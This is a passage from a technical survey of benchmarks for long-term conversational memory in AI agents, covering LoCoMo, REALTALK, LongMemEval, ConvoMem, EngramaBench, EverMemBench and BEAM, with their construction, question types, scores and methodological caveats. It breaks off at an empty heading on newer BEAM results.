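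A summary has about 130 tokens for a session of more than 600, so it leaves out most details. In a session dated 25 May 2023, for example, Melanie says she ran a charity race for mental health "last Saturday". The summary mentions the race but not the day, even though the model was prompted to include time references wherever possible. If someone asks when Melanie ran the race, a retriever that returns this summary scores perfect recall, but the reader can't answer the question from it.

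Single-hop scores fell by 24 points, compared with 11 for multi-hop. A likely reason is that single-hop questions are more often about small details that a summary omits.

Observations kept more of the detail. With five retrieved items, they gave a multi-hop F1 of 36.3, compared with 31.2 for turns and 26.0 for summaries. They also gave the reader less text to process, averaging 19 tokens each compared with 30 for turns. Their advantage shrank with more items. At 25, observations scored 41.2 on multi-hop questions, compared with 38.7 for turns, but did worse than turns on single-hop questions.

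### REALTALK's real conversations

Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that conversations written by models may not reflect the nuances of real ones. REALTALK has ten conversations between real people, collected from ten participants who each exchanged messages with two partners. Each conversation lasted 21 days, with sessions on most days, and has more than 16,000 words. The messages contain more noise and casual language than LoCoMo's.

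In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) track evidence through each stage of retrieval. They count 8,944 turns and 728 questions in the dataset, and describe 108 of the questions as multi-hop. Many of these ask for a judgement about a person, like the surprise-party question in the previous section. They give the example "Does this person behave irresponsibly?", where the evidence might be one episode about health precautions and another about obligations at work.

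LoCoMo's multi-hop questions more often combine facts a speaker stated outright. The key word in a judgement question may not appear in the evidence. Someone who skips a shift without telling anyone is unlikely to write "I was irresponsible", so searching for "irresponsible" won't find the message about the skipped shift.

Judgement questions are also harder to annotate. If a person has behaved irresponsibly on five occasions, any two of them might support the answer, but the annotators may have marked only two. An agent that finds two of the others could answer correctly and still have zero evidence recall. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko warn that the annotated evidence may be incomplete, especially for questions that require inference.

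Papers disagree about which REALTALK questions are multi-hop. *REMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, reports groups of exactly the same sizes under different names:

| Number of questions | Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko | *REMem* |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Factual | Multi-hop |
| 319 | Temporal | Temporal |
| 108 | Multi-hop | Commonsense |

*REMem*'s names are probably the original ones. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for embedding models, also lists both multi-hop and commonsense questions in REALTALK. Retrieval results support this too. In Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's tests, the top five retrieved turns contained only 39% of the evidence for the 301 "factual" questions, compared with 81% for temporal questions. If most of the 301 needed only a single fact, recall should have been much higher.

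The 108 judgement questions need several pieces of evidence, whatever their label. They have 327 evidence turns in total, or about three each. Of these turns, 33 are photos or other media with no text in the released data, so a text-based retriever can't find them by their content.

If *REMem* names the categories correctly, REALTALK has no single-hop category. To get a single-hop score, a tester would have to look for questions whose evidence lies in one session. Overall scores would also be hard to compare with LoCoMo's, because more than half of the usual LoCoMo set is single-hop. *REMem* found that every method did worse on REALTALK and concluded that it is the more challenging dataset, but the different mix of questions could explain some of the gap.

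### What a single long conversation can test

Because the same two people talk for months, the wrong passages in LoCoMo closely resemble the right ones. Suppose each stored turn includes its speaker's name, and Caroline wrote half of the 588 turns in a conversation. Under the BM25 weighting given earlier, "Caroline" gets a weight of about 0.7, while a word that occurs in only one turn gets about 6. The name therefore does little to narrow the search, and the agent has to distinguish one of Caroline's hobbies or trips from all her others. It also has to track which speaker did what. Maharana and colleagues found that models given long histories were especially likely to credit an event to the wrong person.

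A test requires less processing when many questions share one history. A memory system has to process about 166,000 tokens to store all ten LoCoMo conversations, and can then answer all 1,986 questions. The shorter version of LongMemEval has a separate history for each of its 500 questions, so the system has to process more than 57 million tokens.

It also lets a tester study how one stored memory serves different questions. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, used LoCoMo partly for this reason. They wanted to estimate how useful each memory is, so that an agent could decide which to delete. They couldn't estimate this for 67% of the memories that LoCoMo's questions required, because the retriever never returned those memories. An agent that deleted memories with no recorded benefit could therefore delete evidence that it needed but its retriever had missed.

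LoCoMo's main statistical weakness is that it has only ten conversations. About 28 of its 282 multi-hop questions share each history, so the questions are not independent tests. If a system handles one pair of speakers badly, many of its answers will be wrong for the same reason. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, a single system's accuracy ranged from 56.4% on one LoCoMo conversation to 73.2% on another. REALTALK has the same problem, with ten conversations and only ten participants.

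The histories are also short by current standards. Some of the models that Maharana and colleagues tested in 2024 could hold only a quarter of an average LoCoMo conversation, so those models needed a way to select parts of it. A model with a million-token window can now hold all ten conversations at once and leave most of the window unused. High accuracy on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that a memory system would handle a history too long to read in full.

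In the REALTALK tests in *REMem*, giving the reader the full conversation history worked almost as well as using the best memory system. With the full history, the reader's answers scored 65.1 from a judge model. The only memory system to score higher was REMem itself, at 65.3, and its advantage came from the temporal questions. On the 301 questions that the paper calls multi-hop, the full history scored 60.1 and the better version of REMem scored 58.8. On the 108 judgement questions, the scores were 55.6 and 53.7.

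A tester who uses either dataset should therefore include a full-history condition. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope has a ready-made adapter, *LoCoMo*, that can run both this condition and an evidence-only one. The datasets are still useful for testing the retriever, because evidence recall measures whether the search found the marked turns, even if the model answering the question could have done so without the search.

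Scores can be compared only when they use the same measure. EvalScope marks LoCoMo answers by F1, as the 2024 paper did, while many newer papers use a judge model. On REALTALK, the full-history answers scored 65.1 with the judge model but below 30 on word overlap. Comparing a judge score from 2026 with an F1 score from 2024 would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress made.

Finally, LoCoMo has no category of questions that checks whether an agent has replaced an old fact with a new one. An agent that kept reporting 27 bird species after the user had reached 32 could still do well on LoCoMo. *Hippocampus* (2026), which tests a memory module on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval, includes knowledge updates in its list of abilities for LongMemEval but not in its list for LoCoMo. The speakers do get new jobs and pets in the event graphs, but the annotators removed contradictions between sessions.

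## Questions whose evidence is planted among unrelated chats: LongMemEval and ConvoMem

The LoCoMo team wrote questions about existing conversations, so the evidence lay wherever the speakers had happened to mention it. For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues wrote each question first, then created chats containing the evidence and inserted them among unrelated chats. They compare this to the "needle-in-a-haystack" test, in which a model must find a short statement planted in a long document. ConvoMem, a much larger benchmark that Salesforce researchers released in November 2025, also plants its evidence.

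### How to plant a question

Wu and colleagues built each question in six steps. The question about weekly hours in peak season, mentioned earlier, is one of their examples.

1. They picked an attribute from a list of 164, covering demographic details, lifestyle, everyday situations, life events and belongings. The attribute in this case is occupation. Llama 3 70B, a language model, wrote a paragraph about an invented user, a digital marketing specialist who averages 40 hours a week and works up to 50 in peak campaign seasons.
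2. They wrote a question and its answer. Language models proposed about 1,000 questions for each question type, and human experts kept roughly 5%, after a good deal of rewriting. The question here is "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" The answer is 50.
3. They split the answer into evidence statements. One is that the user works an average of 40 hours a week. The other is that the hours go up by 10 a week in peak season. The original paragraph mentions 50 hours, but neither statement does.
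4. They hid each statement in its own chat. One language model played the user and another the assistant, for up to ten rounds. The "user" had instructions to ask for help with some task, mention the fact in passing, and avoid the other statement. The 10 extra hours come up while the user is asking for help with a résumé and LinkedIn profile.
5. Annotators checked every chat and edited about 70% of them. They made sure that the right statement was there and the other one wasn't, reworded stiff phrases, especially about dates, and marked where the evidence was.
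6. They shuffled the evidence chats into a set of distractor sessions and gave every session a date. In the example, the evidence sessions are from 1 and 3 May 2024, and the question comes on 20 May.

Half of the distractor sessions are simulated chats that the same pipeline generated from other attributes. A quarter come from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations, and a quarter from UltraChat, a set of conversations written by language models.

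The working-hours question is a collecting question with two facts. An agent that finds only the 40-hour average may answer "40", which looks like a good answer, but one that finds only the 10-hour increase has a clue that it is missing a starting figure. The chat that mentions the increase is also easier to find, because it contains the phrase "peak campaign seasons".

Mentioning facts in passing makes the test harder for systems that decide what to store as the chats come in. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, on 97 of the questions, using short histories of three to six sessions. Coze often failed to record facts the user had given indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

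### Two sizes and six question types

Wu and colleagues call the two standard versions LongMemEval-S (about 115,000 tokens per question) and LongMemEval-M (500 sessions, or about 1.5 million tokens). A third file contains only the evidence sessions.

In September 2025, Wu and colleagues released a cleaned version of LongMemEval because some of the history sessions interfered with the answers. For instance, if a distractor session mentioned that the user owns a violin, "four" would no longer be the right number of instruments. *HeadMem* (2026), a paper on a retrieval method, reports that the cleaned LongMemEval-S has about 48 sessions and 105,000 tokens per question. Results from the original and cleaned versions aren't strictly comparable, so testers should report which one they used.

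*LycheeMemory V2* gives the number of questions of each type:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session-user | 70 | The length of the user's commute |
| Single-session-assistant | 56 | The name of a restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended |
| Single-session-preference | 30 | Camera accessories for someone who uses Sony equipment |
| Multi-session | 133 | The number of instruments the user owns |
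| Temporal-reasoning | 133 | The months since the user last visited a museum with a friend |
| Knowledge-update | 78 | The user's most recent family trip |

These counts include 30 abstention questions, which rest on a false premise. One asks how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, although the user has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank. The correct response is to say that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank.

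Temporal and update questions often need several sessions too. For the museum question, the history includes a visit with a friend in January and two later visits, one with the user's father and one for a lecture. An agent has to find the January visit and rule out the later two. For the family trip question, the user mentions a trip to Hawaii last month in one chat and a trip to Paris last week in another. An agent that finds only the Hawaii chat will give the wrong destination.

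Up to 344 of the 500 questions could therefore have scattered evidence, rather than 133, but they don't need many sessions each. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) gives an average of 1.9 evidence sessions per question across the benchmark. The 156 single-session questions need one each, so the other 344 must average about 2.3.

The labels in the construction files are even less helpful than the official type names. "Single_hop" covers only the single-session-user type, not the other two single-session types, and "two_hop" is one of two labels for multi-session questions. A tester can instead sort the questions by the evidence sessions that the released data lists for each one. The data also marks the turns that contain the evidence, so a tester can check a retriever that stores turns instead of sessions.

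LongMemEval-S now leaves little room for improvement. In 2024, GPT-4o scored between 61% and 64% when it read the full history. Chanhnourack's retrieval system, with Claude Opus as the reader, got 479 of the 500 questions right in one run and 475 in another. Chanhnourack developed the system on the same questions, so it might do less well on new ones, but another system, Chronos, had already reached 478 in March 2026. A strong system makes only 21 to 25 errors across the six question types, so its single-hop and multi-hop scores can't differ by much.

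### ConvoMem and the number of evidence turns

Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, set out to make a larger test in which the amount of scattering is under the tester's control. It has 75,336 questions, with evidence in one to six turns. Each evidence turn is in a separate session of 80 to 120 turns. (The paper calls turns "messages" and sessions "conversations".)

One question with three evidence turns asks how many Nvidia shares the user owns. The user buys 50 shares, later buys another 30, and then sells 20, so the answer is 60. An agent that misses the sale will say 80.

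The questions come from invented people in business roles, such as IT administrators and financial analysts. For each person, language models generated a batch of situations, turned each situation into a question with its answer and evidence turns, and wrote full sessions around those turns. The same process produced the distractor sessions.

Pakhomov and colleagues then checked that each question needed all its evidence by removing the evidence sessions one at a time and rejecting the question if a model could still answer it. Models also had to answer correctly at least twice in a row with all the evidence and fail with none. The researchers used small models such as GPT-4o-mini for this, so that a wrong answer in the real test would be more likely to reflect a memory problem than a hard question. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed every check.

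The check guards against shortcuts like those in HotpotQA, although a stronger model might still find one.

| Category | What the agent must do | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4–6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User facts | Recall what the user said | 7,642 | 4,405 | 2,170 | 2,516 |
| Assistant facts | Recall what the assistant said | 10,000 | 911 | 886 | 948 |
| Changing facts | Give the latest value | – | 9,931 | 4,020 | 4,372 |
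| Abstention | Recognise that the answer is missing | 10,000 | 2,952 | 1,958 | – |
| Preferences | Apply the user's tastes to a new request | 4,982 | 97 | – | – |
| Implicit connections | Take account of circumstances the user doesn't repeat | 4,236 | 2,538 | 772 | – |

In an implicit-connection question, the user might ask for weekend plans weeks after mentioning a broken ankle. A good answer suggests plans that don't involve much walking.

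The mix of question categories changes with the number of evidence turns. Almost all the questions with six evidence turns are about user facts or changing facts, while those with one include thousands about preferences and missing answers. Comparing overall scores across numbers of turns would therefore mix the effect of scattering with the effect of category. Comparing within a category is safer, and user facts is the best choice because it has at least 651 questions for each number of evidence turns.

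### Accuracy as the evidence spreads out

Pakhomov and colleagues compared a full-history condition with Mem0, which stores extracted facts and retrieves some of them for each question. With 300 sessions in the history, the results were roughly as follows:

| Evidence turns | Full history | Mem0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 61% | 23 |
| 3 | 75% | 38% | 37 |
| 6 | 83% | 25% | 58 |

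Scattering the evidence made little consistent difference when the model could read everything. Accuracy dipped when the evidence was spread over three turns but was almost the same at six as at one. Mem0's accuracy fell steeply as the evidence was scattered. This is good evidence that, at least on these questions, the difficulty with scattered facts comes mainly from storing and retrieving them rather than combining them.

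Mem0's score declines less steeply than it would if the chance of finding each fact were independent. With a 61% chance per fact, Mem0 would find all three facts about 23% of the time and all six about 5%, but it scored 38% and 25%. Its misses may cluster in certain histories, or the evidence may be easier to find for questions that have more of it.

The flat full-history result also depends on using a capable model. With six evidence turns and 300 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.4% and the larger Pro model 89.4%, but the smaller Flash Lite scored 52.2%.

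The team also tried a method between full history and retrieval. It divides the history into blocks of ten sessions, has a model extract anything relevant from each block, and gives the extracts to a reader. On implicit-connection questions with 300 sessions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout, the method did better than full history when there was one piece of evidence and worse when there were two:

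| Evidence turns | Full history | Extraction by blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 57.7% |

A plausible reason is that the model judges each block without seeing the others. A remark that matters only when combined with one from another block may look irrelevant and be left out. Someone who tested this method only on single-hop questions would conclude that it was better than reading the whole history.

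### When to move from full history to retrieval

Pakhomov and colleagues recommend giving the model the full history for about the first 30 sessions. They consider this workable but increasingly expensive from 30 to 150 sessions, where block-based extraction becomes attractive. They often favour block-based extraction between 150 and 300 sessions, and they expect retrieval to be the practical choice beyond 300.

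These thresholds are about cost and speed. On user facts, full history was more accurate than Mem0 at every length tested, usually by 15 to 25 points. But at 300 sessions, a full-history answer cost up to 9 cents and took about 23 seconds. A Mem0 answer cost around a tenth of a cent and took three to seven seconds.

The thresholds are also rough. They reflect 2025 prices and a comparison with one retrieval system, and elsewhere the paper puts the switch to Mem0 at 50 to 100 sessions. Sessions in LongMemEval-S average about 2,200 tokens, while ConvoMem's, with 80 to 120 turns each, are probably much longer. Because session lengths vary, applying the thresholds to another system requires converting them to tokens first.

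The accuracy results also make a single threshold for all questions hard to justify. At 300 sessions, switching to Mem0 lowers accuracy by 23 points on questions with one evidence turn and by 58 points on questions with six. An agent that often has to count or list things has reason to keep reading the full history for longer.

### Keeping the evidence fixed while the history grows

The main advantage of planting evidence is that a tester can change the length of the history without changing the question, the answer or the evidence. Lengthening a LoCoMo conversation, by contrast, means writing more about the speakers' lives, which could affect the answers. Wu and colleagues provide a script that builds a LongMemEval history of any length. It draws on a pool of 29,149 outside chat sessions, according to *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark that reuses them.

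Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, used this kind of design to test models on conversations with images. Their histories range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with the same 789 questions at each length. Some questions need one evidence session, while the multi-session ones need three to eight. Two of the models they tested show why it helps to vary the length:

| Model | Evidence | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
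|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | One session | 54.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Several sessions | 44.1% | 35.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | One session | 74.4% | 67.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Several sessions | 30.1% | 27.3% | 22.4% |

As the history grew, Kimi's gap widened from 11 points to 23 because it had more trouble with scattered evidence. Qwen's gap narrowed from 44 points to 21, but only because its single-session score fell sharply.

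Planting evidence also lets researchers compare evidence placed right next to the question with the same evidence spread through a long history. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for facts that users introduce, correct or ask the agent to forget, and found that spreading the evidence out consistently lowered accuracy.

Planting the evidence also makes its labels more reliable than REALTALK's, because the location of each planted fact is known. A distractor session can still contain an unmarked copy of a fact, but such copies can be searched for.

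### Why planted evidence can be too easy to spot

In a real history, the sessions that don't answer a question are often about the same subject as the ones that do. A keen musician might have dozens of chats about instruments, including some they rented, sold, tried in a shop or bought for a child. An agent counting the instruments they own would have to exclude these. LongMemEval draws its distractors from other attributes and outside sources to avoid conflicts, so it has far fewer sessions that could be mistaken for evidence.

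*MOSAIC* takes its distractor text from LongMemEval's pool and goes further by removing sessions that mention the people or things in the evidence. This keeps the distractors from making the reference answer wrong, but if a question contains a distinctive name, any session with that name is probably evidence. A simple word search would therefore do much better than it would on a real user's history.

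Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026), in *UTILMEM*, measured how much the subject of the distractors matters to the reader. They gave three Qwen3 models all the evidence sessions for a task, such as writing a plan or a summary, and then added distractors. Some were about unrelated subjects, while others shared names and vocabulary with the evidence but were no use for the task. Judge models compared the results with an answer written from the evidence alone, which counted as 100. With ten distractors, the scores were:

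| Reader | Unrelated distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 |

Since no evidence was missing, the difference between the columns comes from how the models handled the distractors. Similar distractors hurt performance more than unrelated ones, especially for the smallest model. With 40 distractors, the larger models did almost as badly with unrelated sessions as with similar ones, so the number of distractors matters too.

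The size of the drop from 100 is harder to interpret because Qing and colleagues got their starting score by lightly paraphrasing the reference answer. A model writing a fresh answer from the same evidence would probably score below 100 even with no distractors, so the distractors may not account for the whole drop. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two columns.

Pakhomov and colleagues also argue that a system could recognise LongMemEval's evidence sessions by their style, because the distractors come from other datasets. However, only half of the distractors come from other datasets (ShareGPT and UltraChat). The pipeline that produced the evidence sessions also produced the rest. A system that identified every ShareGPT and UltraChat session would cut a 48-session history to about 25 sessions, and would still have to find the evidence among them.

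Subtler cues may also reveal which sessions contain evidence. Annotators edited most of the evidence sessions by hand, and may not have edited the simulated distractors as carefully. Most of the evidence statements are near the start of their sessions, although the annotators tried to vary the position. A system that stored only the opening turns of each session could do better on LongMemEval than it would with real users, who may mention something important at any point.

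Planted evidence can still be hard to find. Chanhnourack traced one LongMemEval question in detail, "How many different doctors did I visit?" The evidence is in three of the 45 sessions. The main embedding search and a keyword search both missed all three, and a baseline that read ten retrieved sessions replied that the history contained no doctor visits. A broader embedding search found all three. The reader then had to count Dr Patel only once, although two sessions mention the name, and leave out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering. Chanhnourack describes this case as unusual, and the system's main searches found nearly all the evidence for other questions.

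Testers who plant their own evidence can check whether it stands out from the distractors by training a classifier to tell the two apart. When Ren and colleagues tried this on *MemLens*, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. That rules out obvious differences in style, but the distractors can still be too far off topic. To avoid this, Qing and colleagues had a model write distractors that share five to ten keywords with an evidence session but have a different purpose. For the instruments question, such a distractor might be a chat about choosing a guitar for a nephew. It would need careful checking, because if the user decides to keep the guitar, the correct answer becomes five.

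## Evidence spread across topics, speakers and groups: EngramaBench, EverMemBench and BEAM

LoCoMo, LongMemEval and ConvoMem spread evidence over sessions. Among newer benchmarks, EngramaBench spreads it over different areas of one person's life, EverMemBench over many colleagues and their group chats, and BEAM over a single conversation that can run to ten million tokens.

### EngramaBench: areas of one person's life

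*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) uses five invented people: a professor, a startup founder, a musician, a product lead and a PhD student. Each has 20 dated conversations with an assistant between late 2025 and early 2026, covering five recurring areas of life. The PhD student, Kai, talks about research, coursework, wellness and career preparation, among other things. A language model wrote the conversations from a plan that set out each person's background, how their story develops and which threads link the areas.

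Each person has 30 questions, which makes 150 in total:

| Type | Questions per person | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-area | 6 | Recall facts from one area |
| Cross-area | 6 | Combine facts from two or more areas |
| Temporal cross-area | 6 | Work out dates or changes across areas |
| Synthesis | 4 | Draw a conclusion that no conversation states |
| Unanswerable | 8 | Recognise that the question rests on something false |

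An invented example of a cross-area question about Kai is "Which exam fell in the same week as a half-marathon?" The exam would come up in a chat about coursework and the race in a chat about wellness.

According to Acuña, the facts behind a cross-area question never appear together in one conversation, so these questions are multi-hop by the session rule. Single-area questions can also be multi-hop, because the evidence could lie in several chats about the same area, such as coursework. The data lists the evidence conversations for each question, so a tester can check whether it is multi-hop.

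Acuña compared three systems, all with a 2024 version of GPT-4o as the reader. One read the full history. Mem0 retrieved the top 20 extracted facts. The third, Engrama, is Acuña's own proprietary system. It stores people, events and areas of life as a graph, and retrieves a connected region of the graph for each question. The scores below are out of 100:

| Question type | Full history | Engrama | Mem0 |
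|---|---|---|---|
| Single-area | 73.4 | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Cross-area | 62.9 | 65.3 | 52.7 |
| Temporal cross-area | 39.0 | 32.3 | 23.6 |
| Synthesis | 33.1 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| Unanswerable | 97.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

So the system that did best within one area did not do best across areas. But Engrama's lead on cross-area questions is only 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points that each of the 30 questions is worth. The lead also depends partly on how Engrama words its answers. When Acuña removed the component that puts an answer into the required form, such as a name or a number, Engrama's cross-area score fell to 60.3, below the full-history score.

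More surprisingly, Engrama and Mem0 both scored higher on questions that span two areas than on questions within one, Mem0 by 24 points. Combining facts from two areas is unlikely to be easier than finding one fact, so the two sets of questions probably differ in other ways. The single-area questions may ask for more exact details, which Mem0 could have lost when it extracted facts from the conversations, as LoCoMo's session summaries lost the day of Melanie's race. The difference between a system's single-area and cross-area scores is therefore a poor measure of how much a change of topic matters.

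The benchmark's overall score is an even weaker measure of how well a system uses scattered evidence. The three factual question types together make up half of the score, and unanswerable and synthesis questions a quarter each. Mem0 scores 48.1 overall, and 25 of those points come from declining to answer unanswerable questions.

The histories are also short enough for GPT-4o to read all 20 of a person's conversations at once, for about two cents per question. EngramaBench is better suited to diagnosing errors by topic than to deciding whether an agent needs a memory system.

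### EverMemBench: many speakers in many groups

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of group chats at a company with 170 employees. The benchmark, EverMemBench, has five projects, each with three group chats and about 38 participants. The results below come from the revised version of the paper, which has 2,400 questions. Its abstract describes conversations of over a million tokens, but its statistics give an average of about 845,000 per project and 4.2 million in total.

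Before writing any chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the projects into about 2,100 tasks, each with an owner and a deadline, and made some tasks depend on decisions in another group. It then wrote the chats one workday at a time, using the task schedule, summaries of earlier weeks and a profile of each speaker. Some people, especially managers, belong to more than one group.

Some of the multi-hop questions use chains that were already in the chats. Hu, Chen and colleagues planted the evidence for others by splitting a rule between two messages. One message links a situation to a code name, and the other explains what the name means. The second message doesn't mention the situation, so an agent has little reason to look for that message until it has read the first. The question also suggests a more general rule that doesn't apply in this case.

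To remove questions that don't require the chat history, the team gave each one to four language models without the history. They rejected a question if most of the models answered it correctly and with high confidence. They then checked that the marked part of the history, and no other part, was enough to answer the question, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

### A worked example from EverMemBench

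One multi-hop question concerns the colleague who wrote the Swagger documentation (a description of how other software can use a service) for user authentication. It asks how long after finishing that task the colleague started the next independent one. The answer is 81 days. An agent has to:

1. Work out who the colleague is. The question doesn't give a name, and several people discuss Swagger. A message from 9 May shows that it is Jiahui Zhao.
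2. Find when Zhao finished. On 13 May there is a message saying the work will be done that day, but the message that actually marks it as complete is from 15 May.
3. Find Zhao's next task, which starts on 4 August, after more than two months of other people's messages.
4. Count the days between the two dates.

This is a chain question because the agent must identify Zhao before looking for Zhao's tasks. All the evidence is in one group chat, so multi-hop questions in EverMemBench don't always require evidence from several groups.

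### Single-hop and multi-hop accuracy

Hu, Chen and colleagues tested three readers with the full history, with only the annotated evidence, and with four memory systems. The table includes MemOS, the memory system with the highest multi-hop score for each reader:

| Reader | Question type | Full history | MemOS | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Single-hop | 83.6% | 71.4% | 99.5% |
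| GPT-4.1-mini | Multi-hop | 2.4% | 18.9% | 98.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Single-hop | 77.9% | 67.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Multi-hop | 0.0% | 6.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Single-hop | 97.7% | 69.0% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-hop | 26.5% | 10.8% | 88.4% |

The abstract wrongly gives 26% as the multi-hop accuracy "even with oracle evidence", which is actually Gemini's score with the full history. With only the evidence, Gemini scored 88% and GPT-4.1-mini 98%, so two of the three models can usually combine the facts once they have them. Llama did much worse even with only the evidence, and often declined to answer when the evidence looked fragmented.

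Without any chat history, GPT-4.1-mini answered 2.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With the full year of chats, it answered only about one more of the 249 correctly. It also answered 15% of the single-hop questions correctly without any history, so some of them are evidently guessable, and single-hop scores slightly overstate memory.

The comparison between full history and MemOS is less controlled because the prompts differ. The full-history prompt included an instruction for the reader to reply "NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION" if the chats didn't contain the answer, and the prompt for the memory systems did not. Some of the readers' failures with the full history may be refusals that a different prompt would have prevented.

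### Why group chats make combination harder

In a group conversation, the agent has to match each remark to the right person and task before it can combine evidence. "I finished it today" could come from any member of the group, whereas in a chat between one user and an assistant it has only one possible speaker. If the agent confuses two colleagues early in a multi-hop chain, it will follow the wrong person's work from then on.

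People working on the same project also use the same words. EverMemBench has a question about how long Luhao Zhao spent on a site map. In the conversations, three people say on nearby dates that something has been archived in Confluence, the company's document system, so a search for that phrase finds all three. Most memory systems found the distinctive message that marked the start of the task, but didn't find its end.

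One single-hop question asks for the link to a finished design. The designer posted that link in a brief message, two days after a longer, more detailed one that linked to an earlier version. Every system that Hu, Chen and colleagues tested returned the earlier link.

Memory systems also fail on chains that cross threads in other question types. In one question classed as an update, a later instruction replaces the usual way of fixing a serious fault with a named emergency plan, and a message in another thread explains what the plan involves. All the memory systems found the plan's name, but none found the explanation. In most answers, the system chose an option that paired the right name with invented steps.

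Hu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is tracking people across groups, rather than the length of the history. Their results don't fully separate the two, because the evidence-only condition removes nearly all the other speakers' messages and also shortens the history from about 845,000 tokens to a handful of messages.

Their other evidence is that accuracy, averaged over all systems, falls from 54.5% for questions involving one group to 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three. Every score for three groups is a multiple of 1/11, so there are probably only 11 such questions. The comparison also appears to mix question types, and questions involving two groups may include more of the harder types.

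Temporal questions were hard even when readers had the evidence, and the best reader scored 60%. How days are counted may explain some of the errors. One reference answer counts 4 April to 10 April as seven days, including both ends, and the paper lists "6 days" as a typical wrong answer. The 81 days in the Swagger example, however, leave out the starting day. A reader can find both dates and still be marked wrong for using the other convention.

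### Reading later EverMemBench scores

By September 2026, overall accuracy had reached 62.3% in *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) and 77.9% in *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026). Only 249 of the 2,400 questions are multi-hop, so both figures mostly reflect performance on other kinds of questions. The largest groups test whether an agent applies a team's rules to a new situation. *SpeakerMem-R1* still lists multi-hop questions among its weaker results.

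The benchmark's "fine-grained recall" score combines the multi-hop questions with 213 single-hop and 300 temporal ones, so it can't substitute for a separate multi-hop score. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns against reading such combined scores as a single ability.

Comparisons between papers are also risky. Plain BM25 search scored 52.5% in *SpeakerMem-R1* but about 30% in *Propose, Verify, Commit*. The search method was the same, so the difference probably comes from the reader models or settings.

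### BEAM: one conversation of up to ten million tokens

In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier benchmarks make long histories too easy by joining unrelated chats, which an agent can tell apart. Their benchmark, BEAM, has 100 conversations, each about one user's continuing project, such as investing in property, building an app or planning a wedding.

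A language model first wrote a timeline of the user's project, then the user's messages, the assistant's replies and any follow-up questions. For the longest conversations, it wrote ten linked timelines. Some cover successive periods in the user's life, while others cover the stages of one long project.

Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. GPT-4.1-mini picked out points in the timeline and wrote questions about them, and human annotators chose the valid ones. "Information extraction" questions test plain recall, such as how much capital the user had put aside to start investing ($50,000). "Multi-hop reasoning" questions combine facts from separate parts of the conversation, such as how many banks the user considered for a mortgage (two, Halkbank and Ziraat Bank). Many later papers call this category "multi-session reasoning".

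The example about capital shows that recall questions aren't always simple. A very similar question in the knowledge-update category has the answer $60,000. If both questions come from the same conversation, as they appear to, an agent that always gives the latest figure would get the recall question wrong.

A judge model scores each answer against a list of required points. It gives 1 for a point that the answer covers fully, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The score for the question is the average across these points.

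### Recall and combination as BEAM grows

Tavakoli and colleagues tested four readers that are now old. These are the results for Llama 4 Maverick, out of 100, first with the full history and then with the top five retrieved passages:

| Length in tokens | Full history: recall | Full history: multi-hop | Top five: recall | Top five: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 51.0 | 15.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 |
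| 500,000 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 40.2 | 31.3 |
| 1 million | 48.9 | 17.4 | 43.1 | 24.5 |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

The gap was already large at 100,000 tokens, and up to a million tokens it didn't grow steadily with length. At 10 million, recall from retrieved passages held up while multi-hop accuracy fell sharply. Two of the other three readers showed the same pattern. The third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, already scored only 13 on multi-hop questions at a million tokens and stayed at that level at 10 million.

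The full-history scores at 10 million tokens are a poor measure of how well models read long histories, because none of the models could take in that much text. They saw only the most recent part of the conversation, so most of the evidence was probably missing.

The fall in multi-hop accuracy at this length is also measured on only 20 questions, because there are 10 conversations of 10 million tokens (*Mnemon*, 2026). A score of 7.5 is therefore equivalent to one and a half correct answers. The questions also differ between lengths, which could explain some of the fall.

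### Newer BEAM results

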